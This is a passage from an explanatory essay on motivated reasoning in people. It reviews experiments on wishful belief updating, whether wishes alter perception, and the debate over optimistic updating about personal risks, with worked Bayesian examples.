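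Suppose a wish makes the woman discount bad news but not good news. She starts at 50 per cent and reads a study whose result has a likelihood ratio of 3 if favourable and 1/3 if unfavourable. She takes a favourable result at face value and ends at 75 per cent. She treats an unfavourable one as if its ratio were 2/3 and ends at 40 per cent. A Bayesian who took both results at face value would have to start at 50 per cent to reach 75, but at 67 per cent to reach 40. No single prior fits both outcomes, so in principle the wish can be detected.

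The researcher must also know how strong the woman believes the study to be. Another Bayesian, also starting at even odds, might think that such studies give a favourable result three times in seven if the claim is true and once in seven if it is false. She would learn more from a favourable result than from an unfavourable one because favourable results are rarer. She too would end at 75 per cent after a favourable result and 40 per cent after an unfavourable one. An experiment meant to detect the effect of a wish therefore has to control people's beliefs about the source as well as the claim.

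### Changing the wish

One way to separate wishes from prior beliefs is to change what people want without changing their beliefs. Klein and Kunda did this by randomly assigning participants to have a trivia player as their partner or opponent. This is harder in politics, because researchers can't randomly assign people a party and expect them to care about it.

Bolsen, Druckman and Cook came close to separating wishes from prior beliefs in a study of a 2007 American energy law, which Druckman and McGrath describe. They gave people information about the law and told some that Democrats supported it and others that Republicans did. They then told some people they would have to justify their party loyalty, told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law, and gave the rest no instruction. People who expected to justify their loyalty, and those given no instruction, tended to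 favour the law if their own party supported it and oppose it if the other party did. People who expected to justify their opinion of the law ignored the endorsements and relied on the information.

The instruction evidently mattered, but it may not have worked by removing a wish. For someone who usually agrees with a party and has little time, its endorsement is a useful shortcut. Expecting to explain an opinion gives them a reason to read the details, so they need the shortcut less. The instruction about loyalty may also have invited people to cheer for their party without changing their minds. In the conference paper *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that a proper test has to manipulate the motive itself and that no earlier experiment had done so cleanly.

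Researchers can also vary whether people learn what to want before or after they see the evidence. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that this order should not matter to a Bayesian, who reaches the same belief from the same evidence in any order.

### Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing

Another solution is to fix the strength of the evidence. Some experimenters tell people exactly how often a message is right, so that everyone has the same likelihood ratio. *The Fake News Effect*, by the economist Michael Thaler (2022, published in a journal in 2024), goes further and uses evidence that contains no information. If people still respond to it in the direction of their wishes, neither Bayes' rule nor a different prior can easily explain the response.

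His experiment asked factual questions with numerical answers. In one, people were told that the American rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate in 2016. Each person had to give a median, a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them either that the true answer was above their figure or that it was below. The message came from True News, which always told the truth, or Fake News, which always lied, but people did not know which. They had to estimate how likely it was that the message had come from True News.

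Suppose a woman thinks that True News sends the message with probability *p*. She has said that the answer is equally likely to lie above or below her median. If the source is True News, it will say "above" whenever the answer is above, which she thinks has probability ½. If the source is Fake News, it will say "above" whenever the answer is below, which she also thinks has probability ½. By Bayes' rule, her trust in a message that says "above" should be

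(p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p

The same holds for "below". Neither message should change her opinion of the source.

This removes the difference in priors that spoiled the capital punishment experiment. A Republican who thinks murders rose to 70 per million and a Democrat who thinks they fell to 45 each receive a message about their own figure, so each finds the message as surprising as its opposite would have been. The design also rules out explanations based on errors that have nothing to do with wishes. People often react too weakly to evidence, neglect base rates or lean too heavily on their prior beliefs. With a likelihood ratio of 1, there is no evidence to under-react to, and the other errors affect both messages equally.

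In Thaler's model, a person who wants the answer to be high acts as though she had received extra evidence that it is high. She therefore trusts a source that says "above" more than one that says "below".

He ran the experiment in June 2018 with Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of the 987 who passed his checks on attention and comprehension, 897 preferred one party to the other. Participants answered questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees, climate change and racial discrimination. Better answers and better judgements of the source both raised their chance of winning ten dollars.

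People rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not, with a standard error of 0.6. Average trust was about 57 per cent, so the two ratings were roughly 62 and 53 per cent. The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics individually, and it was wider among people who felt more strongly about the parties. People also trusted messages saying they had outperformed others in the experiment.

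Three questions, such as one about the latitude of the centre of the United States, had no political meaning and served as a baseline for ordinary mistakes. People trusted messages about these questions 3.7 points less than welcome political messages and 4.8 points more than unwelcome ones. They seem to have trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little, by roughly equal amounts.

He also found that people trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political questions, but did not trust it more on neutral ones. True News always tells people which way their guess was wrong, so if wishes had already pushed the guess in the welcome direction, the correction would be unwelcome. Some of the prior beliefs that made the capital punishment experiment hard to interpret may therefore have come from earlier wishes.

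Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new people, having registered his predictions in advance. He added political questions and dropped the neutral ones, and the main findings held.

### What else could explain the gap

People might not know what a median is, and someone who gives an average instead will misreport if their beliefs are lopsided. Thaler also asked for upper and lower bounds, and the gap was similar when the guess lay exactly halfway between them.

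People might also have given deliberately wrong guesses to find out whether the message was true. Someone who is sure that a figure lies between 0 and 20 can guess 20, lose a few points for accuracy, and then know for certain whether the message is true. But nobody knew about the messages before the first question, and people scored about the same on that question as on later ones.

The name "Fake News" might have misled participants. If they thought Fake News sent messages at random, the prediction would not change, since a random message is as likely to say "above" as "below". The prediction would change if they thought Fake News was biased against their party, but then a welcome message should have moved their guesses more than an unwelcome one they trusted equally. This did not happen among the half of participants who gave a second guess after the message. Thaler says the data are too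 imprecise to rule out that a few participants thought Fake News was biased against their party.

The second guesses are also evidence about whether people believed what they said. People moved their guesses towards welcome messages more often than towards unwelcome ones. Thaler argues that someone merely cheering for a party would have given the party's answer the first time and had no reason to move. I find this only partly convincing, because someone might cheer a little at each opportunity, though doing so would have cost them money.

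The most serious difficulty is that people may have thought harder after their first guess. A Democrat might hurriedly guess 54 for the murder rate, then decide on reflection that the answer is probably lower. The message "below" now agrees with her revised view, so she is right to trust it. If she thinks at first that the two sources are equally likely, her trust in a message should equal the probability that the message is true. Even a small shift, from 50 to 55 per cent in favour of "below", therefore produces a ten-point gap between her trust in "below" and her trust in "above", about as large as the one Thaler found.

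He replies that people spent almost the same time on the page after welcome news (14.6 seconds) as after unwelcome news (14.8). So they did not dwell longer on one kind of news, but they could have had second thoughts after either. The second-thoughts explanation requires people's first guesses to err against their own parties on most of the topics, though, and there is no obvious reason they would. If reflection reliably moves people towards their party's answer, a wish may be guiding the reflection.

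The design would also miss some wishful people. The woman in the table of odds has a wish of fixed weight, which shaped her beliefs before anyone asked for her median. Her honest median splits those wishful beliefs in half, so she would trust both messages equally. Thaler's gap is therefore evidence that wishes affect how people judge news when it arrives, but it doesn't measure any effect wishes had on their beliefs beforehand.

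It also tests two things at once, that people have the wish he supposes and that the wish affects them. If there is no gap, either the wish or its effect could be missing. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Thaler took advantage of this and used the same method to find out which questions provoke motivated reasoning at all. He concluded that an answer being good news is not enough to provoke it.

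### Judging a study before seeing its result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, stay closer to the capital punishment experiment. They study how people judge the quality of research, and they keep the realistic material that Thaler gave up. In four studies with 4,010 participants, some people rated a piece of politically relevant science before they knew its result, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's ratings show how people judge the method when the result cannot influence them.

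A difference between the two sets of ratings does not by itself show that wishes affected them. The student who was 95 per cent sure about deterrence would have marked down a study that contradicted her belief even if she had no wish either way. Celniker and Ditto therefore measured preferences and prior beliefs separately, and found that each biased the ratings even when the analysis controlled for the other.

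*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, Celniker's 2022 dissertation, used the same design and also studied a case where people's wishes were not about policy. For that case, he measured their feelings about the two parties alongside their beliefs about partisan bias. The title also suggests a use for blinding outside the laboratory, since people who have committed to a view of a study's methods cannot so easily find flaws in them once they dislike the result.

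Evidence that preferences affect judgement separately from prior beliefs is stronger than what Lord, Ross and Lepper had, but it depends on how well the researchers measured those beliefs. Suppose two people both choose 6 on a seven-point scale of how effective a policy is, but one is almost certain it works and the other is only fairly confident. The more certain person probably also supports the policy more strongly. If their difference in certainty leads them to rate a study differently, the analysis will wrongly attribute the difference in ratings to preference. Finer scales reduce this error but don't remove it.

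Paying people for accurate statements of belief does not always reveal what they believe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains that the usual payments work only if money is worth the same to a person however things turn out. A man who would need money badly if he were ill might bet on being ill as insurance, without thinking it likely. The paper suggests that some beliefs that appear self-serving may be measurement errors of this kind, and offers a way to correct for them.

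### Asking people what would change their minds

Lilley and Wheaton ask people how far a fact ought to change their opinion, rather than deciding this themselves. In a survey of 2,000 Americans on nine subjects, they told some people a fact, such as how many recent years were among the hottest on record, according to NASA, and then asked for their opinion on a related question. They asked others what their opinion would be *if* the fact were true. A control group heard nothing about it.

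People who considered a fact as a hypothesis said that it would change their opinion, but people who learned that it was true gave much the same opinions as the control group. This gap between predicted and actual reactions came mostly from facts unwelcome to the person's side. Motivated reasoning predicts that pattern, whereas a general failure to foresee one's reactions would not explain it.

Later in the survey, the participants who had considered the hypothesis learned that it was true. They stood by much of their earlier answer, but on a closely related question they changed their views no more than other participants did. A week later, some of the bias had returned even on the original question.

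This result can also be explained without wishes. People are told to assume that a hypothetical fact is true, but they may distrust the survey that gives them a real one, and they have more reason to distrust it when the fact surprises them. Lilley and Wheaton reduce this problem by asking about figures from a named source, but a person can still doubt that the survey reports those figures fairly. Lilley and Wheaton also suspect that people like to appear open-minded, which is easy while the fact remains hypothetical.

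### The designs compared

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord, Ross and Lepper: both sides read the same studies | The methods of the studies | People rate research higher when it agrees with them | Whether wishes, prior beliefs or trust are the cause |
| Klein and Kunda: chance decides what people want | Prior beliefs, on average | A wish changes judgement | Whether wishes that people bring with them act in the same way |
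| Bolsen, Druckman and Cook: people expect to justify their party or their opinion | The information about the law | What people expect to justify changes their use of endorsements | Whether the wish, the effort or only the stated answer changed |
| Messages of known accuracy | The likelihood ratio | People depart from Bayes' rule, and in which direction | How they treat evidence whose accuracy nobody knows |
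| Thaler: a message about the person's own median | The information in the message, at zero | A wish acts when news arrives | Wishes that shaped the median earlier, and second thoughts |
| Celniker and Ditto: ratings with and without the result | The methods, with measured beliefs taken into account | Preferences affect ratings beyond the measured beliefs | Errors in measuring beliefs, and where the beliefs came from |
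| Lilley and Wheaton: the fact as true or as hypothetical | The content of the fact | People move less than they said they would, mainly for unwelcome facts | Distrust of the survey, and a wish to seem open-minded |
| Little and Nunnari: the wish before or after the evidence | All the evidence that people finally have | Knowing what to want changes what people make of later evidence | Other effects of order, such as better memory for what comes first or last |

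### Why finding the effect is not measuring it

A small standard error shows that a gap exists but does not show that it is important. Thaler could measure his gap with precision because he removed everything else that might move a belief. Most evidence outside the laboratory contains some information, and strong evidence can outweigh a wish. Suppose a wish raises the odds a person gives to a claim by a fifth. Someone who starts at even odds and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 should end up giving the claim a probability of 4.8 per cent, and the wish raises that to 5.7 per cent.

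The same wish could also do great harm. If it acts afresh on each piece of news, ten uninformative messages will raise someone's belief from 50 per cent to 86. If it has a fixed weight, the belief will stay at 55 per cent from the first message to the tenth. An experiment with a single message per question cannot distinguish these cases. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what to read, which may increase the bias, and sometimes suffer for their mistakes, which may reduce it.

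The nine-point figure is also hard to generalise to other people. Thaler's participants were not a representative sample of Americans (64 per cent preferred the Democrats), and he chose topics that he expected to divide the parties. He also acknowledges that his method cannot separate how strongly a person wishes for something from how easily the wish sways their judgement. An auditor may want to keep a client far more than a voter wants a low murder rate, and may also have much better evidence.

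## Whether people see what they want to see

Thaler's participants all read the same words, and their wishes affected only how far they trusted them. Some psychologists think wishes can act earlier, on vision itself. When a football fan insists that a rival player committed a foul, her wish could have affected any of four things:

- Looking: she watched the rival's elbow and ignored her own player's.
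- Seeing: she looked where everyone else looked, but the elbow seemed to her to land harder.
- Labelling: she saw the same contact as everyone else and counted it as a foul.
- Reporting: she doubts that it was a foul but says that it was.

Of the four possible effects of wishes, only an effect on seeing would force psychologists to rethink how vision works. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because experimenters mostly rely on what people tell them, and any of the four could change what people say.

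### A football game and a protest

In November 1951 Dartmouth played Princeton in a rough game of American football. Two psychologists, one from each university, showed a film of the game to students from both and asked them to note any infractions (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954, *They Saw a Game*). According to Dartmouth's Rauner Library (2024), Dartmouth students noted about four infractions by each team, while Princeton students noted about four by their own team and nearly ten by Dartmouth.

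Dartmouth and Princeton students agreed about Princeton's fouls and disagreed only about Dartmouth's. If fans simply saw extra fouls by their opponents, Dartmouth students should have counted more fouls by Princeton than Princeton students did. Perhaps Dartmouth did play dirtier and its students overlooked it. The two groups may also have watched different players or differed on where hard play became a foul. Princeton's star had left the game injured, which gave Princeton students a reason to expect fouls by Dartmouth, whatever they wished to see.

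*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) was a more controlled study. Everyone watched the same video of a demonstration. Half believed that the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half that they were outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against the policy that kept openly gay people out of the armed forces. The viewers played jurors in a lawsuit against the police for breaking up the protest, and decided whether the demonstrators had obstructed or threatened people trying to enter the building.

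Kahan and colleagues showed people footage of a protest and randomly varied what they were told it was for. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about facts such as whether the demonstrators had blocked the door or threatened anyone. So did viewers who shared an outlook but had been told different things about the protest's purpose. Because the purpose was assigned at random, general strictness about protests cannot explain this second disagreement. Kahan and colleagues attribute it to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to assess facts in line with one's group. But what viewers were told changed their expectations as well as their sympathies. Someone who has read about blockades of abortion clinics has some reason to interpret an unclear movement as blocking the door. And whether a demonstrator who stands close and shouts is "threatening" anyone depends partly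 on how the viewer uses the word.

### Drawings with two readings

Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, tried to isolate the effect of wishes on seeing. They told 88 students that a computer would decide which of two drinks they had to taste, fresh orange juice or a lumpy, foul-smelling green smoothie. Some would get the juice if the computer showed a letter, others if it showed a number. A figure that could be read as either a B or a 13 then appeared for 400 milliseconds, and the computer seemed to crash. The experimenter, who had seemed busy with paperwork, asked whether anything had appeared before the crash.

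Balcetis and Dunning excluded 25 students, 15 of them because they had noticed that the figure was ambiguous. Of the remaining students who hoped for a letter, 72 per cent said they had seen a B and none said they had seen a 13. Of those who hoped for a number, 61 per cent said 13 and 24 per cent said B. The others said nothing had appeared.

To test whether students would lie to get the juice, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 other students a clear B or a clear 13. All 28 reported it correctly, including those who would then have to drink the smoothie. So students would not lie outright, but one who was unsure what he had seen might still have reported the answer that got him the juice.

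Another experiment showed students a drawing that can be seen as a horse or a seal, at the end of a game they were losing. The right animal would save them from eating half-liquefied canned beans. Of those who needed a seal, 73 per cent saw one, as did 33 per cent of those who needed a horse. Students might have seen the animal they needed because they expected their luck to turn after a losing run. To check, Balcetis and Dunning had other students follow the same game as proofreaders, with nothing to eat at the end. Of these, 30 per cent saw a seal when the seal was the valuable animal, and 35 per cent saw one when the horse was.

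Two experiments used measures that are harder to fake. In one, a hidden camera recorded whether students looked first at a box labelled "farm animal" or one labelled "sea creature". Of those hoping for a farm animal, 63 per cent looked first at the farm box and 14 per cent at the sea box. Of those hoping for a sea creature, the figures were 31 and 42 per cent. Deliberate misreporting is therefore unlikely, but a first glance shows how someone classified the drawing, which may differ from how it looked to them.

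The other experiment measured how fast students recognised words like "saddle" and "blubber". After seeing the drawing, those hoping for a horse recognised farm words 318 milliseconds faster than sea words, and those hoping for a seal recognised sea words 105 milliseconds faster than farm words. But students who did the word task before the drawing appeared were already faster on the words that matched their hopes, by 73 milliseconds for the horse and 85 for the seal. The drawing added only about 20 milliseconds for those hoping for a seal, and about three-quarters of that group said they had seen a horse, so I don't think this result adds much.

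The last experiment, with 27 students, had the best control. After the horse-seal drawing had vanished, the experimenter said that she had mixed up the rule and the other kind of animal would bring the juice. Students who had noticed both animals, or who would say anything to get the juice, should now have named the other one. All 13 who had first hoped for a farm animal still said horse. Of the 14 who had first hoped for a sea creature, four said seal, eight said horse and two said that nothing had appeared. This is good evidence that students were not just reporting whatever suited them. But most people see the horse by default, so only the four students who said seal provide evidence that a wish changed what students saw.

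### Firestone and Scholl's objections

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that neither this work nor hundreds of similar studies gave good evidence that wishes, beliefs or emotions change seeing itself. They accept that people who want darkness can close their eyes, but say that this, like a simple shift of attention, changes what reaches the visual system and not how it works. They blame the apparent effects on six faults in the research. Researchers test for an effect only where they expect one and never where there should be none; they mistake changes in judgement for changes in sight; they let participants guess the study's aim; they compare pictures that differ in simple features such as shading; they ignore the effects of attention; and they mistake easier recall for better sight.

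One of their tests uses a mistake about the painter El Greco. Some people once supposed that he painted oddly elongated figures because an eye defect made him see the world stretched. But he would then have seen his canvas stretched too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have just thought about an unethical act. The original experimenters had asked for a number on a brightness scale, whereas Firestone and Scholl asked people to choose a matching patch from a set of greys. If guilt made everything look a tenth darker, a room with a brightness of 50 would look like 45, but so would a patch of 50, and people should still choose 50. They chose a darker patch, so the effect on their answers did not come from a change in how the room looked.

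Firestone and Scholl also tested whether memory could explain an apparent effect on perception. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) had reported that people identify moral words, such as "illegal", more accurately than other words when each appears for about a twentieth of a second, and concluded that moral words reach awareness more easily. But moral words are also related to one another, and reading "crime" makes "justice" easier to retrieve from memory. If this explains the advantage, any group of related words should have it. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and then with words about transport, and found the advantage both times.

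Firestone and Scholl also criticised a later experiment by Balcetis and Dunning (2010), in which people threw a beanbag towards a gift card on the floor and the closest throw won it. Throws fell short when the card was worth 25 dollars but not when it was worth nothing, as if the valuable card looked nearer. They argued that people who want to win may aim short in case the bag bounces. Durgin and others had found that people threw farther when trying to hit the card than when trying to land closest to it.

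Balcetis and Shana Cole answered that Durgin's group never compared a valuable card with a worthless one. The group had shown that instructions can change throws, but not that instructions caused the original difference. I think this is right. Balcetis and Cole also described an experiment in which people had to stand a set distance from some chocolate or from dog faeces. If chocolate looks nearer, people should stand farther back from it, and few would guess that the experimenters expected this. The design makes guessing an unlikely explanation, but people who judged the chocolate to be nearer without seeing it as nearer would also stand farther back.

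The psychologists Diane Beck and John Clevenger disputed the comparison between paying attention and closing one's eyes. When people search film clips for humans or vehicles, their visual cortex, including the first area to receive visual signals, becomes tuned to what they are looking for. On this view, a wish that directs attention changes how the visual system works. Firestone and Scholl had allowed that attention can sometimes act in richer ways, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as seeing.

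### Separating a head start from faster evidence

Leong, Hughes, Wang and Zaki (2019) tried to measure bias in seeing and bias in responding in the same people. Participants viewed pictures that each blended a face with a scene, and said which was stronger. Before each picture, a "teammate" or an "opponent" bet 40 cents on the answer. Participants won 40 cents if a teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, and the reverse applied to an opponent's bet. The true blend settled the bets, so participants could not win one by misreporting what they saw, and they earned another 10 cents for each correct answer.

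The opponent's bets served as a control. Reading the word "scene" might make a scene easier to see, but when an opponent bet on a scene, people had a reason to hope for a face. The 30 participants leaned towards the answer they hoped for with both kinds of bet, and those with a stronger bias earned less. A second group of 28 showed the same results.

Leong's group then fitted a drift diffusion model, in which a person choosing between two answers adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two thresholds. A wish could move the starting point towards the hoped-for answer, so that it needs less evidence, which the group treated as a bias in responding. Or it could make evidence for that answer build up faster, which they treated as a bias in seeing.

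Either bias can produce the same proportion of answers. Suppose the thresholds are at 0 and 2, the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, and the picture is an even blend.

| Where the total starts | Average drift | Hoped-for answers | Average time for hoped-for answers | Average time for other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 55% | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

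The model can separate the head start from the faster build-up because it uses the time people take as well as their answers. The version with both biases fitted best, scoring 12,535 on a measure where lower is better, against 12,546 with only the faster build-up, 12,619 with only the head start and 12,735 with neither. The faster build-up alone gave most of the improvement.

The group also scanned the participants' brains and found that activity in visual areas shifted towards the pattern for the hoped-for category. This shift was small and appeared only in the more biased half of the participants, but it was larger in people whose evidence built up more unevenly. The head start was instead associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, which rose before the picture appeared.

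However, a faster build-up of evidence need not mean that people see differently. Leong's group acknowledged that a response bias that grows while a person decides would look the same in the model. *Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* reports the same kind of faster build-up when people merely expected an outcome. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019) found a similar bias in a task that did not depend on making out a picture. People gathered evidence about whether they were in a state that brought more gains than losses. They could not change the state and earned most by judging it correctly, but they stopped gathering evidence sooner when they reached the welcome conclusion.

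### Where the eyes go

The strongest recent challenge to the idea that people see what they want to see is Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*. In one of their experiments, 20 people watched two moving dots in turn and said which was faster. When people follow a moving object, their eye speed depends on how fast the object seems to move, so it measures perception without relying on what they say. One group earned 10 cents for correctly saying that the first dot was faster but only 1 cent for correctly saying that the second was. The other group had the reverse payments. Reports shifted towards the better-paid answer by 1.75 on the study's bias index, but eye speed shifted by only 0.04.

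The bias in the reports is unsurprising, because the payments rewarded it. Someone who was 80 per cent sure that the second dot was faster would still earn more on average by saying "first" (2 cents against 0.8). Leong's bets gave people no such reason to misreport. The result for the eyes is more informative, since people had a reason to want one dot to be faster. But with only 20 participants, the experiment cannot rule out a bias in the eyes about half as large as the one in the reports.

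In another experiment, 60 people looked for digits hidden in visual noise at two places, one of which usually held digits worth more money. They were slightly better at detecting digits there, though the difference was only borderline significant. They also tended to direct their gaze nearer to that place, and the advantage disappeared once Wolf and colleagues accounted for where they were looking.

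Wolf and colleagues also tested the B-13 and horse-seal figures and blends of faces and houses. When people's view of one of these images flipped, their eyes had usually begun to move about a third of a second earlier, though for the B-13 figure the shift came much later. Making people look at a particular spot clearly changed what they saw in the B-13 figure and the blends, but for the horse-seal drawing the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Balcetis and Dunning's students could move their eyes freely, and Leong's had up to four seconds with each picture, so their wishes may have affected what they saw by directing their gaze. This could even explain the brain scans, because someone who looks at a face's eyes takes in more of the face. But Wolf and colleagues did not vary people's wishes in the experiments with ambiguous images, so they showed only that gaze could account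 for the earlier results.

### The part played by ambiguity

There is good evidence that wishes affect what people report and how they label what they have seen, and fairly good evidence that wishes affect where people look. There is little evidence that a wish changes how something looks to a person whose gaze and attention stay the same. A better test would keep people's gaze on one point of the ambiguous figure that can be read as B or 13, and vary only which reading they hoped for.

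Whichever of these a wish affects, it seems to do so only when there is some ambiguity in what people see. All 28 students who saw a clear B or 13 reported it correctly, and many students who hoped for a seal still saw the more obvious horse. We would expect both results if a wish has only a limited influence, which clear evidence can outweigh.

Football games and protests are ambiguous because events pass quickly and because words like "foul" and "threatening" have no sharp boundaries. A slow replay can help with the speed, but viewers who agree about where an elbow landed can still disagree about whether it was a foul.

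## How people respond to good and bad news about themselves

People who understand a piece of news and accept it as true may still change their minds too much or too little in response. Asymmetric updating means changing a belief more after good news than after equally strong bad news. For example, a man might raise his opinion of his driving by ten points when an examiner praises him, and lower it by five when an equally good examiner criticises him. The two reports should cancel out, but he ends up with a higher opinion of his driving than before. After years of mixed reports, he could become very overconfident without ignoring any of them.

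The hard part of comparing how people respond to good and bad news is making the two equally strong. Psychologists have mostly told people how common various misfortunes are and watched them revise their estimates of their own risk, while economists have mostly given people feedback that is right a known proportion of the time.

### Estimating one's own risks

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 people to estimate their chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, the experimenters showed them the average probability for people in similar circumstances. In a second session, the participants estimated all 80 risks again. An average of 30 per cent for cancer was good news for someone who had estimated 40 per cent and bad news for someone who had estimated 10 per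 cent.

People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For every ten points between their first estimate and the average, they moved about 7.2 points if the news was good and 3.3 if it was bad. In all 19 people, the size of the change was more strongly related to the size of the error when the news was good. They remembered good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting cannot explain the gap, which remained when the analysis allowed for how common or familiar the events were. Brain scans showed that activity in part of the right frontal lobe followed the size of unwelcome errors less closely in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire.

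Several later studies with the same task found the same gap. The dispute is about whether it has anything to do with wishes.

### When bad news is really good news

The average risk people are shown is about other people, and they may have good reason to think their own risk is different. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the apparent optimism is a statistical artefact and found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

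One of the objections from Shah's group concerns how the experimenters sort news into good and bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in their reply, *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, illustrate it with a person who puts her own risk of robbery at 10 per cent and a typical person's at 40. She then learns that the typical risk is 30 per cent. The experimenters count this as bad news because 30 is higher than 10, but it is good news in that robbery is less common than she thought.

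Her odds of being robbed are 1 to 9, and she thinks that a typical person's are 2 to 3. Whatever she knows about herself (good locks, perhaps, or a quiet street) therefore divides the odds by 6. If the typical odds are really 3 to 7, Bayes' rule puts hers at

3/7 × 1/6 = 1/14

which is a probability of about 7 per cent. She should lower her estimate from 10 to 7. The experimenters expected her to move up towards 30, so they record a move of three points in the wrong direction after "bad news". She looks like a stubborn optimist although she has done exactly what the evidence requires.

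Experimenters can also mistake bad news for good. A taxi driver who works at night might put his own risk at 40 per cent and a typical person's at 10. When he hears that the typical risk is 30, the experimenters count it as good news, but he should raise his estimate to 72 per cent. Mislabelled news therefore creates a false appearance of optimism only if more people are like the woman with good locks than like the taxi driver.

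Sorting the news correctly does not remove the whole problem. Suppose that the true typical risk is 30 per cent, and that people had guessed either 50 (so that the figure is good news) or 10 (so that it is bad news). Everyone in this table follows Bayes' rule:

| What people know about themselves | Own risk before and after good news | Own risk before and after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| It halves their odds | 33% to 18%, a move of 16 | 5% to 18%, a move of 12 |
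| It makes no difference | 50% to 30%, a move of 20 | 10% to 30%, a move of 20 |
| It doubles their odds | 67% to 46%, a move of 21 | 18% to 46%, a move of 28 |

In the table, people who think themselves safer than average change their estimates more after good news, and people who think themselves less safe change theirs more after bad news, even though the example gives none of them any wishes. Shah's group simulated 52 people, 93 per cent of whom thought themselves safer than average, and found the familiar optimistic pattern of larger changes after good news than after bad.

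Garrett and Sharot replied that real participants differ from the simulated ones. The simulated people's knowledge about themselves multiplied their odds by 0.70 on average. In an earlier experiment by Garrett and Sharot, the average was 1.12, which was not reliably different from 1, and another research group had found 1.55. But an average of ratios is a poor guide here. If one person's circumstances halve the odds and another's double them, the average is 1.25, although the two effects cancel out. So with an average of 1.12, the typical participant could still think herself somewhat safer than others.

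Garrett and Sharot's other replies are better. In two studies, people had estimated the typical person's risk as well as their own. The gap between responses to good and bad news remained when the news was classified as good or bad by their estimates of the typical risk. Garrett and Sharot also calculated how far each of 32 people should have moved under Bayes' rule. People came closer to the correct amount after good news than after bad news.

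### How skewed figures create a false bias

Shah's group predicted that if the task's design produces the bias, the bias should reverse for pleasant events. Their participants did appear pessimistic about pleasant events, but Garrett and Sharot attributed this result to the figures the participants saw, most of which were low.

The reason is arithmetic. If the true rate of an event is 20 per cent and people guess at random between 0 and 100, guesses that are too high miss by 40 points on average and guesses that are too low miss by 10. If everybody then moves halfway towards the truth, those who guessed too high move 20 points on average and those who guessed too low move 5. People therefore look optimistic when the event is an illness, because the large moves follow good news, and pessimistic when it is a prize, because the same moves follow bad news.

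Garrett and Sharot simulated a thousand experiments in which people made random guesses and then moved a random part of the way to the truth. With the event rates from two of Shah's experiments, a false bias appeared in every simulation, optimistic for unpleasant events and pessimistic for pleasant ones. With rates spread evenly around the middle of the scale, it appeared in 5 per cent of simulations, the share of significant results expected by chance.

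According to *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017), Shah's other three experiments had a similar fault. In these, the experimenters invented the average by adding or subtracting 17 to 40 per cent of a person's own estimate, so people with high estimates saw larger corrections. Across all five experiments, bad news about pleasant events differed from people's estimates by 13.6 points on average, and good news by 7.3.

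These criticisms explain the pessimism, but they also confirm that the task can produce an apparent bias where none exists. The original experiment was less vulnerable to this than Shah's, because its events had probabilities between 10 and 70 per cent and people could answer only between 3 and 77 per cent. The analysis also compared each change in estimate with the size of the error, which corrects for much of the problem.

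Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment on everyday events in the coming month. They took the true rates from a survey of what had happened to 227 people in the previous month, and chose events whose rates centred on 50 per cent. For unpleasant events, the 142 participants moved their estimates 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, they moved them 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* reports a similar pattern in healthy people, who moved their estimates 12.5 points after good news and 8.0 after bad news about unpleasant events, but 7.8 after either kind of news about pleasant ones. People with depression showed no clear gap between good and bad news for either kind of event.

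In both experiments the gap is about four points for unpleasant events and one point or less for pleasant ones. If a design flaw shifts the two gaps by equal amounts in opposite directions, averaging them should cancel it. The average is about 2.5 points in Garrett and Sharot's experiment and 2.3 in the other. These averages are rough estimates. Marks and Baines suggest that people may care more about avoiding harm than about gaining something pleasant, in which case the four-point gap would be the right figure for unpleasant events. Neither experiment found a statistically reliable difference between pleasant and unpleasant events.

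### Events that nobody cares about

If wishes cause people to respond differently to good and bad news, the difference should disappear for events they have no wishes about. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested this with neutral events in three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total. They still found what looked like the usual bias, although the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis.

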